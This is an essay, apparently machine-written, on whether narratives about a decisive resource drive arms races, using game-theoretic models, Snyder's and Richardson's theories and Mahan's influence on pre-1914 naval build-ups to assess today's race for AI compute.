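# Do strategic narratives about where power lies drive arms races? From sea power to AI compute

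## What does it mean to say that a narrative drives an arms race?

Strategic writers have often named a single resource as the source of national power. In the 1890s it was the battle fleet, later it was the bomber and the missile, and now it is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI). In its simplest form, the claim that such narratives drive arms races is that a government builds fleets or data centres because it has been persuaded that they decide which state dominates. Its rivals then build them too, because they have heard the same narrative or seen the first government building.

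Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, gave the AI version in 2017 when he said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". According to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that view had become commonplace in the world's capitals two years later, and more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives. Governments also had ordinary reasons to want a useful new technology, and many would probably have written plans for it whatever Putin said, so the initiatives don't show that the view caused them. One of the experts in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* warned that leaders who believe themselves to be in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly". Quite possibly they will, but we don't know how much the same leaders would have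 built if they had believed the stakes were lower.

### Narrative, doctrine and decisive resource

A strategic narrative is a public account of how the world works, who the rivals are and what the nation must do to prevail. The term comes from the study of diplomacy. Miskimmon, O’Loughlin and Roselle (2018), in *Strategic Narrative*, describe such narratives as a way political actors try to create a shared understanding of the past, present and future of international politics, and so shape how others behave at home and abroad. They can fail, since politicians can repeat a narrative for years without influencing anyone.

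Miskimmon and his co-authors distinguish three levels of narrative. A system narrative describes the international order, an identity narrative describes the nation's character and goals, and a policy narrative explains why the nation needs a given policy and how it will work. For AI, the system narrative might be that advanced AI decides who leads the world, the identity narrative that America leads the free nations, and the policy narrative that America must therefore have more data centres than China. They think persuasion is more likely when the levels fit together. That may be one reason why accounts built around a single resource spread so easily, since the same word can be used in both the theory of world order and the budget.

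They also distinguish between how a narrative is formed, how it is projected through speeches and news, and how audiences receive it. Projection leaves the most evidence because speeches are public. But an arms race depends on how the narrative is received by the few people who control military and industrial budgets, and by their counterparts in the rival state.

A strategic doctrine is more specific than a narrative. It is a worked-out theory of how to win or keep power, from which a state can derive a building programme, as navies could from the theory of sea power that the American officer Alfred Thayer Mahan published in 1890. A narrative can spread without any settled doctrine behind it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, recounts how the Biden administration used the story of a race with China to justify keeping advanced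 chips out of China, while officials under Donald Trump used it to justify spreading American chips as widely as possible. Both administrations told the public that America had to win, but their policies differed because they disagreed about what winning meant.

The decisive resource is the one thing that, according to a narrative, determines who holds power. Leaders' belief that a resource is decisive can affect their behaviour even if the belief is wrong. *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry*, published by TRENDS, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, therefore treats the leading powers' perceptions as a factor in their own right, focusing on how they expect a technology to affect the future balance of power.

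For AI, the resource is compute, the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the reasoning that leads from compute to world power, along with doubts about it. For at least a decade, deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) has steadily improved as data and compute have increased. On this reasoning, enough such progress would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. AGI could then speed up AI research itself and lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. Some writers conclude that the first state to reach superintelligence would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large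 enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. One can accept the early steps and reject the last, since more compute might produce better AI without giving any state dominance over others.

### Arms races, parallel build-ups and markets

The phrase "arms race" goes back at least to the late 1850s, when journalists applied it to the British and French navies. Here it means a build-up in which each rival builds at least partly in response to what the other builds. In a parallel build-up, two states build at the same time without responding to each other.

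An arms race and two independent build-ups can look identical from the outside. Suppose two neighbouring states each add four warships a year, and then one cancels its programme. If the other keeps adding four because it wants them to patrol distant colonies, the states were never racing. If it cuts back to two, at least half of its building was a response to its rival. Rivals seldom cancel whole programmes, so historians have to rely on what officials said and on smaller changes of plan.

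Mutual response alone does not make an arms race, because companies also respond to each other all the time, often more quickly than states do. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, describes an industry in which profit drives innovation and in which revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. In an arms race, the rivals have to be states, or firms acting on a state's behalf, and they have to be seeking power over each other and not only sales.

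That line is hard to draw with AI. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) forecast many AI arms races, but it also compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which have so many uses that civilian and military work on them are hard to separate. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that an AI arms race existed. Both essays described military competition in AI, though, and differed largely over whether to call it an arms race.

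The word "race" is also ambiguous. America's AI Action Plan of 2025 compares the AI race with the space race, which America won. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon and AI has no such endpoint, and that in past arms races new weapons soon spread to every state with the means to make them. In an arms race in the usual sense, rivals build up weapons, and this can go on for decades. People who expect AGI to confer a decisive strategic advantage are describing a sprint to a single prize, which would reward haste much more strongly. Whichever picture is right, a state that believes it is in a sprint has additional reasons to hurry.

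Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing assessments of its capability are imprecise and often wrong. Compute may appeal as a measure partly because it can be counted. Analysts can estimate chips and megawatts much as naval attachés once counted hulls, but these estimates do not measure what the AI can do.

### Race talk, a race and a winner

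Talk of a race can do harm even where nobody is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assess the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They worry that either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds the risks that follow if somebody wins. In slides put online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2019), he asks whether AGI would leave room for many winners and whether one party could gain a lead that nobody could challenge. He also writes "Beliefs matter" next to the point that AGI may at some point seem imminent.

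The three kinds of risk can easily occur separately. Suppose there is talk of a race but no actual race. Officials in one country wrongly believe that a rival is about to overtake them, so they waive the safety tests on a military AI system, which then fails and kills people. Or suppose that two states do race, but both take every precaution. Nobody dies in an accident, but one state ends up able to dictate terms to the other.

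Later writers took up the distinction but mostly wrote about safety. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. Chatham House (2023), the London institute for international affairs, worried that racing states might sidestep ethical principles altogether. These are reasoned warnings, not measurements. They also concern how carefully states and companies build, whereas the claim about arms races concerns how much they build and why. A narrative could make everyone careless without increasing the total number of chips, or double that number without weakening safety tests. So even very good evidence that race talk has weakened regulation does not establish that it has caused a build-up.

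Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including competition between companies for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. This leaves open whether the rhetoric caused those shifts or resulted from them.

### Three hypotheses

The causal hypothesis is that the narrative produces the race, and that without it the states concerned would have built none of the resource or far less of it. The AI version is often a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

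The amplifier hypothesis gives the narrative a smaller role. Material causes such as wealth, geography, hostile neighbours and new technology start the build-up, and the narrative enlarges or steers it. A rich state with an enemy next door will arm in some way, but a narrative may persuade it to order eight battleships instead of four, or battleships instead of coastal forts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article against the view that America must give up regulation in order to win, takes roughly this position when it holds that the arms race narrative "both reflects and reinforces" a tendency to see rivalry as more zero-sum than it is. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), observes that the states and firms that control the infrastructure behind AI use many policies to keep their advantage and deny it to competitors. That advantage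 would give them a motive to do so even without a narrative about AI and power.

Lastly, the justification hypothesis holds that leaders decide first, for reasons of profit, party politics or ordinary security, and then find a narrative that makes the decision respectable. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, defines strategic narratives partly in these terms, as tools leaders use to give events a meaning that justifies what they want to do. The post adds that scholars had not yet demonstrated how such narratives work.

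Insincerity is weaker evidence for the justification hypothesis than it seems. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some promoters of the AI race believe their own story while others engage in threat inflation, presenting the rival as more capable or more hostile than the evidence supports. But if a lobbyist who doesn't believe the story uses it to persuade a legislature, the narrative has still caused the spending. For the justification hypothesis to hold, the people who control the money must have already decided to spend it. Even then, the story may limit their choices later, since narratives constrain what leaders can say and do, as Miskimmon and colleagues point out. A minister who has told voters for years that the nation's survival depends on its fleet will find it awkward to cancel a battleship.

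The amplifier hypothesis is the hardest of the three to refute, because almost any history fits it. It is informative only if its defenders specify how much the narrative added to the arms race or which choice it changed.

### Five tests

A narrative that took hold after the spending began cannot have caused the original decision to spend, though it may have helped to sustain the spending. Establishing the order means comparing the date when the people in charge of the budget adopted the narrative with the date when they committed the funds. Ships and data centres take years to finish, so the date of a launch or an opening ceremony is little help. A case from diplomacy shows how easy it is to overlook the order. Miskimmon and colleagues argue that American and Iranian leaders made space for the 2015 nuclear agreement by using narrative skilfully, and that the two sides' narratives could align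 only when President Obama recognised Iranian grievances about America's part in overthrowing an earlier Iranian government. But the statement they quote comes from an interview in July 2015, as the negotiations ended, and by their own account President Rouhani had come to office in 2013 determined to have a deal. The change of narrative may well have helped, but the will to agree seems to have existed already.

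Decision-makers who believe a narrative should also use it in cabinet papers and staff memoranda, where there is no public to impress. If it appears only in speeches, that is evidence for the justification hypothesis. But private use doesn't prove belief, because officials and companies also make sales pitches to each other in private. Transformer repeats a report that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in funding; one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Historians have archives for the naval cases, but most internal papers on AI remain closed, and interviews and leaks are a poor substitute.

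A further test compares states that heard the same narrative but had different interests. If a theory of sea power reaches a dozen governments and landlocked and maritime states alike start to build battleships, the theory has evidently persuaded some of them to build ships that their circumstances didn't call for. If only states with coasts, money and enemies build, their circumstances explain most of the result. The comparison is harder to interpret when the resource is useful to everyone. Widespread purchases of compute could mean that a narrative has persuaded governments around the world, or that many of them want better hospitals and tax offices.

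Two states are in an arms race only if each is responding to the other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rests part of its case for restraint on the premise that a state's own actions influence how likely its adversary is to race. If that premise is false of two states, they are building up in parallel, and restraint by one would not slow the other. Evidence of a response would be a change in one side's plans that follows, and refers to, a change in the other's. In an intermediate case, one state responds to a build-up that exists mainly in its own intelligence estimates. This is not yet an arms race, because the supposed rival is not responding to anything, but it can become one if what the first state builds alarms the rival into responding.

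The hardest test is to estimate what states would have built without the narrative. The evidence for this baseline has to come from spending trends before the narrative spread, plans that already existed, and the behaviour of similar states that the narrative did not reach. The causal hypothesis predicts a large gap between the actual build-up and the baseline, while the justification hypothesis predicts almost none. For compute the baseline is high, because companies would buy a great many chips to sell AI services even without a rival state. Only building beyond that baseline, or building of a different kind or in a different place, can count as an effect of the narrative.

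## How could a story about power change what states build?

A government that orders a fleet or a row of data centres has usually compared building with holding back. A narrative can affect the decision only by changing that comparison or who makes it. It might persuade ministers that the resource is worth more than they had thought, or that a rival will build it regardless of what they do. It might give shipyards or chipmakers an argument that wins votes for their contracts. It can also make fleets or data centres a mark of rank, so that governments want them partly because the leading powers have them.

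### The prize and the rival

A small game shows how the first two beliefs work. Two states each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race for a resource or restrain themselves. The table gives one state's payoffs, which are invented numbers for how much its government likes each outcome. Its rival has the same payoffs.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
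| **State races** | V − 3 | 1 |

V is the value of having the resource alone, and 3 is the cost of racing for it. If both states race, both pay for the build-up and neither gets ahead, so each ends up with 1.

Suppose V is 5, so that racing alone is worth 2. A state that was sure its rival would hold back would hold back too, since 4 is better than 2. If it was sure the rival would race, it would also race, since 1 is better than 0. If it is unsure, its choice depends on p, the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is p + 1. So restraint is at least as good as racing when p is 1/3 or more.

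For other values of V, the state needs p to be at least 1/(8 − V), which is 1/2 when V is 6 and 2/3 when V is 6.5. When V is 7, the state would have to be certain that its rival won't race. Above 7, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

A narrative can therefore start a race by raising V or lowering p. Suppose two governments each give the other a 60 per cent chance of holding back. They hold back when V is 5, but race if a theory of world power persuades them that V is 6.5, even though p is unchanged. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a narrative of this kind among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever reaches something like AGI wins. The two governments would also race if V stayed at 5 but a story about the rival's ambitions reduced p from 60 per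 cent to 20. This second kind of story can be self-fulfilling, because a rival that sees the first state racing does best to race too, which makes the original warning look well founded.

The two kinds of belief need different remedies. If V is 5 and the problem is mistrust, inspections or a few years of good behaviour might raise p enough to end the race. If both governments think V is 8, proof of the rival's restraint would not help, because each would only conclude that it could take the prize.

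Stories about power also emphasize how bad it is to come second. Suppose that restraining alone is worth −2 instead of 0. At V = 5, a state now holds back only if p is at least 3/5. But only a bigger prize, not a greater fear of defeat, can make a state race against a rival that is certain to restrain itself.

There is a little evidence that people reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which RAND, a research organisation, asked participants how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. But nobody assigned these beliefs at random, and people who already favour aggressive policies may find first-mover advantages easier to believe in. Participants also didn't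 have to live with the consequences of what they recommended.

### When the race itself is dangerous

The only downside of racing in this game is the effort and money it takes. A race to AGI might also end in a catastrophe for everyone, a danger that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also published by RAND, includes in its model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. One country develops AGI first and receives A, while the other adopts it later and receives B. If they go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war.

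A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, the game has two stable outcomes, one with both countries at the baseline pace and one with both accelerating, and both countries prefer the first. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the gain is 2. With c at 1, both accelerate. With c at 3, they can agree to keep to the baseline pace and neither has a reason to cheat. But if a narrative persuades them that A is 16, the gain rises to 3.5 and the dilemma returns.

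Governments could believe that AGI will be enormously valuable and still see little reason to hurry, provided they also believed that latecomers would get most of the value. To race, they would also have to believe that the winner takes nearly everything. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) disputes that belief, arguing that American national security circles are training for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a marathon of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or armed force rather than its invention. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise trace an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. They propose making a country's AI industry more resilient, which could make coming second easier to survive.

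In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always accelerate too, however large c is, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. This result assumes that a second reckless country adds nothing to the risk, which the report lists among the assumptions that future work might drop. If two reckless programmes were much more dangerous than one, a country might sensibly go slowly even if its rival was racing.

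Beliefs about timing matter as well. In a second version of the model, the countries choose their pace again in every round until AGI arrives. Let q be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, C a country's interim return when both go at the baseline pace, and F its interim return from accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − q)/q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

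With the earlier numbers and c at 1, the term in square brackets is 1. If C exceeds F by 0.5 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 0.11 and restraint holds. If the chance is 50 per cent, the left side is 1 and restraint fails. So an announcement that AGI is close can set off a race even if nobody changes their mind about the prize, the rival or the danger. But the example assumes that the steady country earns more in the meantime. Companies that sell AI probably expect the opposite, and if F is larger than C, restraint fails in this version whenever the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma. Countries might still hold back under the threat of permanent retaliation, but only if each could detect the other's cheating.

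Abraham and colleagues conclude that the outcome between the United States and China depends on their shared perceptions of risk and reward. Their model gives both countries the same beliefs, so it cannot represent a narrative that has convinced only one of them. In the smaller game, convincing one government is enough to make both race. Suppose one government thinks V is 8 and the other thinks it is 5. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would have been willing to show restraint, but it expects the first to race and so races too.

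RAND's model also treats the prize (A) and the danger (c) as independent, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that whatever raises A also raises c. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then a race for it makes war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. Rendall and colleagues note that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but doubt that governments would do so over a technology that still looks like science fiction.

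*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a teacher of philosophy, calculates how much danger would turn the dilemma into a problem of trust, in which a state would rather pause than race ahead if its rival had paused. If losing control of the AI would be as bad as victory would be good, the chance of losing control has to exceed 50 per cent. If it would be nine times as bad, a 10 per cent chance is enough. The essay points out that Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 per cent or more. Their estimates are a weak guide to the behaviour of states, since the people who would have to sign an agreement are in government and may value winning very differently.

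These models can show which beliefs would be enough to cause a race, but they don't measure what any government believes, and their results change with the choices the modeller allows. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modelled the United States and China and found that mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would have produced the most economic growth.

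### How carefully the racers build

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that has already begun, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A rival's success is as good as the team's own at e = 0 and as bad as a disaster at e = 1.

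When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. That chance rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. Narratives matter in this model mainly through e, which depends on what a team thinks would happen to it if the other side won. A government that expects permanent subjugation will have an e close to 1, even if its rival's aims are only commercial.

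Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, one in three if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if both know both capabilities. With full knowledge, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a team with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider mistakes about the lead. But if a leader followed the same rule and believed an intelligence report that wrongly put its lead at 0.3, it would halve its safety level. Threat inflation would then have made the leader less careful, even though the rival was no closer.

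The teams in this model cannot choose to stay out of the race or to spend more on it. Abraham and colleagues similarly criticize the model for leaving out the incentives behind investment. The model supports the worry that hostile narratives make racers careless, but it gives no reason to think that these narratives make them build more.

### Who gains from the build-up

The explanations so far treat each state as a single decision-maker weighing its own interests. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder looked inside the state to explain why so many great powers of the industrial age expanded until they seriously damaged themselves. He found groups with narrow interests in colonies, armaments or economic self-sufficiency, including whole industries and branches of the state. These groups logrolled, trading support for each other's programmes. They could hardly ask the public to pay for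 their private benefit, so they argued that the nation could be secure only if it expanded. Statesmen who had to hold the coalition together made the same argument.

The game can represent such a coalition if the decision-makers receive a private bonus b for building, whatever the rival does. At V = 5, restraint then requires p to be at least (1 + b)/3. A bonus of 1 doubles the required confidence in the rival from 1/3 to 2/3, and with a bonus of more than 2 the decision-makers will always race. The nation's interests haven't changed, and the narrative serves to keep taxpayers from noticing that the coalition's payoffs differ from the nation's.

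Logrolling also produces a fiercer ideology than any of the groups intended. Robert Kelly (2012) explains in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a blog post on the theory, that none of them really wants a war, but their separate demands add up. Foreigners hear this ideology too and begin to align against the country. A story that a coalition invented for its own taxpayers may thus reduce p among a rival's officials, who can't easily tell whether it is meant to win support at home or describes an actual plan.

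According to Snyder, the proponents often came to believe their own rationalisations, and so did the wider population. The justification and causal hypotheses can therefore both be true of the same narrative at different times. It can start as an excuse for a fleet that the coalition already wanted and, twenty years later, be the reason that new ministers with no financial interest in shipbuilding believe the country needs one.

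Snyder also describes the content of such beliefs: gains and losses are cumulative, attack is easier than defence, and threats make other states give way. One of his examples is the British fear in 1898 that a few French explorers at Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile, might dam the river. This would ruin Egypt's economy and provoke a revolt. Britain would then lose the Suez Canal, its navy would be cut off from India, a mutiny would follow there, and finally the whole British economy would collapse. Snyder finds that no step in this reasoning stands up to scrutiny, yet it helped bring Britain and France to the brink of war. The argument that leads from compute to world dominance has the same form, with each step making the next one matter more. It could still be sound, but someone has to check every step, and a coalition that profits from the conclusion is unlikely to do so.

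Snyder's theory is about expansion, of which arms were only a part, and it doesn't predict that every lobby succeeds. He found the myths in all the great powers, but in extreme form only in Germany and Japan. Soviet leaders retreated when the evidence went against them. Kelly attributes the difference to what Snyder calls cartelisation, in which a few concentrated groups in heavy industry and the military capture policy. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance between Snyder's cases and lobbying by today's technology industry. On Snyder's account, the influence of that lobbying on policy should depend on how many other organised interests share in the decision.

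### Possessions as marks of rank

States sometimes want something because the states they admire or envy have it. If the narrative is that great powers are the ones with battle fleets, a fleet brings its owner some standing even if there is no enemy for it to fight. In the game, this standing works like the coalition's bonus, except that it goes to the whole government and perhaps the public too.

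A state that buys for rank will probably copy the leading power, even one on the other side of the world, and watch its neighbours less closely than a state that buys for security would. It will want whatever is most visible, such as a battleship with a famous name or the largest supercomputer in the region, and may neglect the gunnery practice or the engineers needed to make it useful. If many small states without serious enemies buy flagships they can't properly crew, rank is a more likely explanation than fear.

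But status is relative, so a weapon bought for prestige loses that value once every state has one. Some states will then stop competing, and others will order something bigger. Two neighbours that each want the larger flagship are in an arms race, even if neither has ever felt threatened.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the causes of war between the two world wars, described arms races without any choices or payoffs. Let x be one state's armaments and y its rival's. The speed at which the first state arms is

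dx/dt = ky − ax + g.

A state arms faster the more arms its rival has (ky), slows down as its own arms become a burden (−ax), and has some reasons to arm that don't depend on the rival's arsenal (g). Richardson thought of g as grievances, but it could also represent ambition or trade routes. The rival's equation is the same with x and y swapped.

If the two states are identical and a is larger than k, their armaments level off when each has g/(a − k). With a = 0.5, k = 0.3 and g = 2, that level is 10. If k, which measures how strongly each side reacts to the other, rises to 0.4, the level doubles to 20. At k = 0.5, both sides keep building until something outside the equation stops them, such as bankruptcy or war.

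A strategic doctrine can change either g or k. The claim that a trading nation needs a fleet to protect its ships raises g, and the claim that it must always have more battleships than its rival raises k. For AI, the equivalents might be the claims that the economy needs data centres and that America must have more of them than China.

Suppose first that neither state reacts to the other's arms, so k is 0. With g = 2, each settles at 4. A doctrine that doubles g raises each to 8, and this is a parallel build-up because neither is responding to the other. If k is 0.3 instead, the same doubling raises both from 10 to 20, because each state also reacts to the extra arms its rival builds under the doctrine. Here the rivalry amplifies the effect of the narrative, which reverses the roles in the amplifier hypothesis.

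Doubling g leads to the same 20 as raising k to 0.4. As with the two neighbours who each added four warships a year, only a cut by one side would show which had happened. If one side disarmed completely, the other would settle at g/a, which is 8 if the doctrine had raised g and 4 if it had raised k.

The doctrine can increase both states' arms even if it persuades only one government. If k rises to 0.4 in one state and stays at 0.3 in the other, their arms levels settle at about 13.8 and 12.3 respectively. The second state has 23 per cent more arms than before, although it hasn't adopted the doctrine and is no more fearful by temperament.

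Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. But governments anticipate each other and change their minds, so k and g don't stay fixed for long. The equations are most useful for specifying what someone means by claiming that a doctrine caused an arms race.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain what states do by power and insecurity, would object that states' circumstances, rather than talk, determine p and V in these models. States live under what realists call anarchy, with no authority above them that can protect them or enforce a promise. A rival that sounds friendly may change its intentions while keeping its weapons, so p is low for good reason. V depends on what a resource can do in war, which is a matter of engineering. Even without a myth about power, states that want only safety can alarm each other, because one state's steps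 to protect itself can make another feel less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disagrees with, made an argument of this kind about AI in 2024. He thought that any agreement to hold back would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because the incentive to break out and the fear that others would do so are too great. If he is right about the incentives, governments will discover them with or without essays like his, and will soon stop believing any narrative that denies them.

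Realists also have an explanation for why the narrative and the build-up appear together. When a new weapon changes what states can do to each other, strategists write about it and governments buy it, so the technology causes both.

This reply is convincing when the true numbers are far from the point at which behaviour changes. If V is really 15, a narrative that puts it at 20 makes no difference, and neither does a peace movement that puts it at 10. Talk can change a government's decision only when the government is close to indifferent or its estimates are badly wrong.

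But badly wrong estimates are common. Snyder tested realism against his own theory and argued that in the worst cases the belief in expansion persisted despite overwhelming evidence that it was making the state less secure. A state that responded only to real power would have stopped expanding. Realists can answer that such states suffered for their mistakes, as Germany and Japan did, but a correction through defeat in a world war comes long after the arms race.

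Anarchy doesn't determine p either. Britain and France each have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other's cities, and no world government restrains them, yet neither arms against the other. A realist would point to their alliance and common enemies, and both exist, but officials in London don't recalculate the threat from Paris every year. They have a settled idea of what France is, which differs from the one British officials held for a long time before the Entente Cordiale of 1904.

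Realism is weakest when nobody has yet seen the resource in use. Governments could not know the value of a bomber fleet before a major air war, just as they can't know the value of superintelligence now. There are always many worst cases, and no government can afford to guard against all of them. So even if a prudent state under anarchy assumes the worst, as realists may argue, fear alone doesn't determine which worst case it prepares for.

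## Did Mahan's theory of sea power cause the naval races before 1914?

In 1890 nobody could say with confidence what an armoured battle fleet was worth. Steam engines, steel and the torpedo had transformed warships, and the great powers had hardly used the new ships against each other. That year Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History, 1660–1783*, in which he used the wars of the sailing era to answer the question. Over the next 25 years Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan all built great battle fleets, and naval officers in all four countries quoted him. His theory is therefore a strong test case for whether narratives cause arms races.

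### What Mahan argued

Mahan thought Britain had risen above its European rivals because it controlled the sea. Overseas trade made the country rich, the wealth paid for a navy, and the navy protected the trade and the colonies and ports that served it. France had great fleets at times, but Louis XIV spent his money on land wars and let his ships decay. Mahan listed six conditions for sea power: a country's position, its coastline and harbours, the extent of its territory, its population, its national character and its government.

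Mahan's advice on fighting was narrower. Borrowing from Antoine-Henri Jomini, a Swiss writer on land warfare, he held that a navy should keep its battleships together, seek out the enemy's main fleet and destroy it. The winner would then have command of the sea, meaning it could use the sea and keep the enemy off it. He thought coastal forts and raids on merchant ships were poor substitutes. The Jeune École, a group of French officers, disagreed. They expected the weaker fleet to stay in port, so there would be few great battles and the war would mainly be against trade. Hobson points out in *The German School of Naval Thought* (1996) that this was a fairly accurate forecast of 1914–18.

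Mahan used "sea power" to mean both a navy's control of the sea in war and a nation's commercial use of it in peace, and he wrote as if the second depended on the first. Yet merchants can sell abroad without warships to protect them if their goods are cheap and nobody is at war. The double meaning turned a theory of naval war into an argument for a large peacetime navy. The argument set no limit on the navy's size, because it implied that a country would need more ships as long as its trade kept growing.

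Mahan wrote his book for Americans, assembling it from his lectures at the new Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Classics of Strategy's *Alfred Thayer Mahan* describes it as partly a polemic for a bigger United States Navy, which was then so decrepit that Oscar Wilde joked about it. Mahan expected a canal through Central America to make the Caribbean a major trade route and a place where the powers would clash, and he wanted battleships there by then.

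Little in the argument was specific to America, though, so any campaigner could list which of the six conditions his own country met. Naval officers also had a professional interest in believing that navies decided the course of history, and many believed it before Mahan gave the idea a name and two centuries of examples. In 1885, for example, after Chile had beaten Peru at sea and then invaded it, a Chilean naval journal declared that the peoples who ruled the sea surpassed all others in wealth and power.

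### Fleets that were already growing

Congress ordered the first ships of America's steel navy in 1883, seven years before Mahan's book appeared. Benjamin Tracy, the navy secretary, made a case much like Mahan's in his annual report for 1889, and he cited the book as an authority once it was published. Mahan had been teaching at the War College since 1886, so his ideas could have reached Washington before the book came out, but the rebuilding had begun three years before he started teaching there.

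Still, threats explain less in the United States than in the other three countries. No great power was preparing to attack it in 1890. It could have settled for coastal defences and cruisers, as many American officers preferred, but it bought battleships, and by 1909 sixteen of them had sailed round the world. Theodore Roosevelt, who sent them, took much of his reasoning about naval power from Mahan. This influence had limits. The General Board, a committee of senior officers, wanted to keep roughly level with the German battle fleet, but according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Influence of Thinkers and Ideas on History*, the American public would not pay for that until the country entered the First World War.

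In Britain, the naval buildup even more clearly began before Mahan's book appeared. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 provided for ten battleships and dozens of smaller vessels, and ministers adopted the two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy was to match the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia. When Mahan's book came out a year later, the British welcomed its praise of their naval history, and Oxford and Cambridge gave him honorary degrees. He helped those who were asking for more ships, but the two-power standard was already policy and France and Russia were already seen as the enemy.

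Mahan claimed that more of his works had been translated into Japanese than into any other language. The translation of his most famous book appeared in 1896, and instructors at the naval staff college drew on his work. But Japan already had its own reasons to build a fleet. It had just fought China, and Russia, Germany and France had then forced it to give back part of what it had won. It began a large programme of battleships and armoured cruisers, also in 1896. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Classics of Strategy cites, concluded that the theory more often justified this expansion than inspired it. Japanese naval officers later used the theory against the army when competing for money.

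Germany was the last of the four to start its large naval programme, in 1898, so its leaders had the most time to read Mahan first. In 1894 Kaiser Wilhelm II told a correspondent, "I am just now not reading but devouring Captain Mahan's book". Ludwig Borckenhagen, a naval officer, translated the book into German, and the navy put a copy on every ship.

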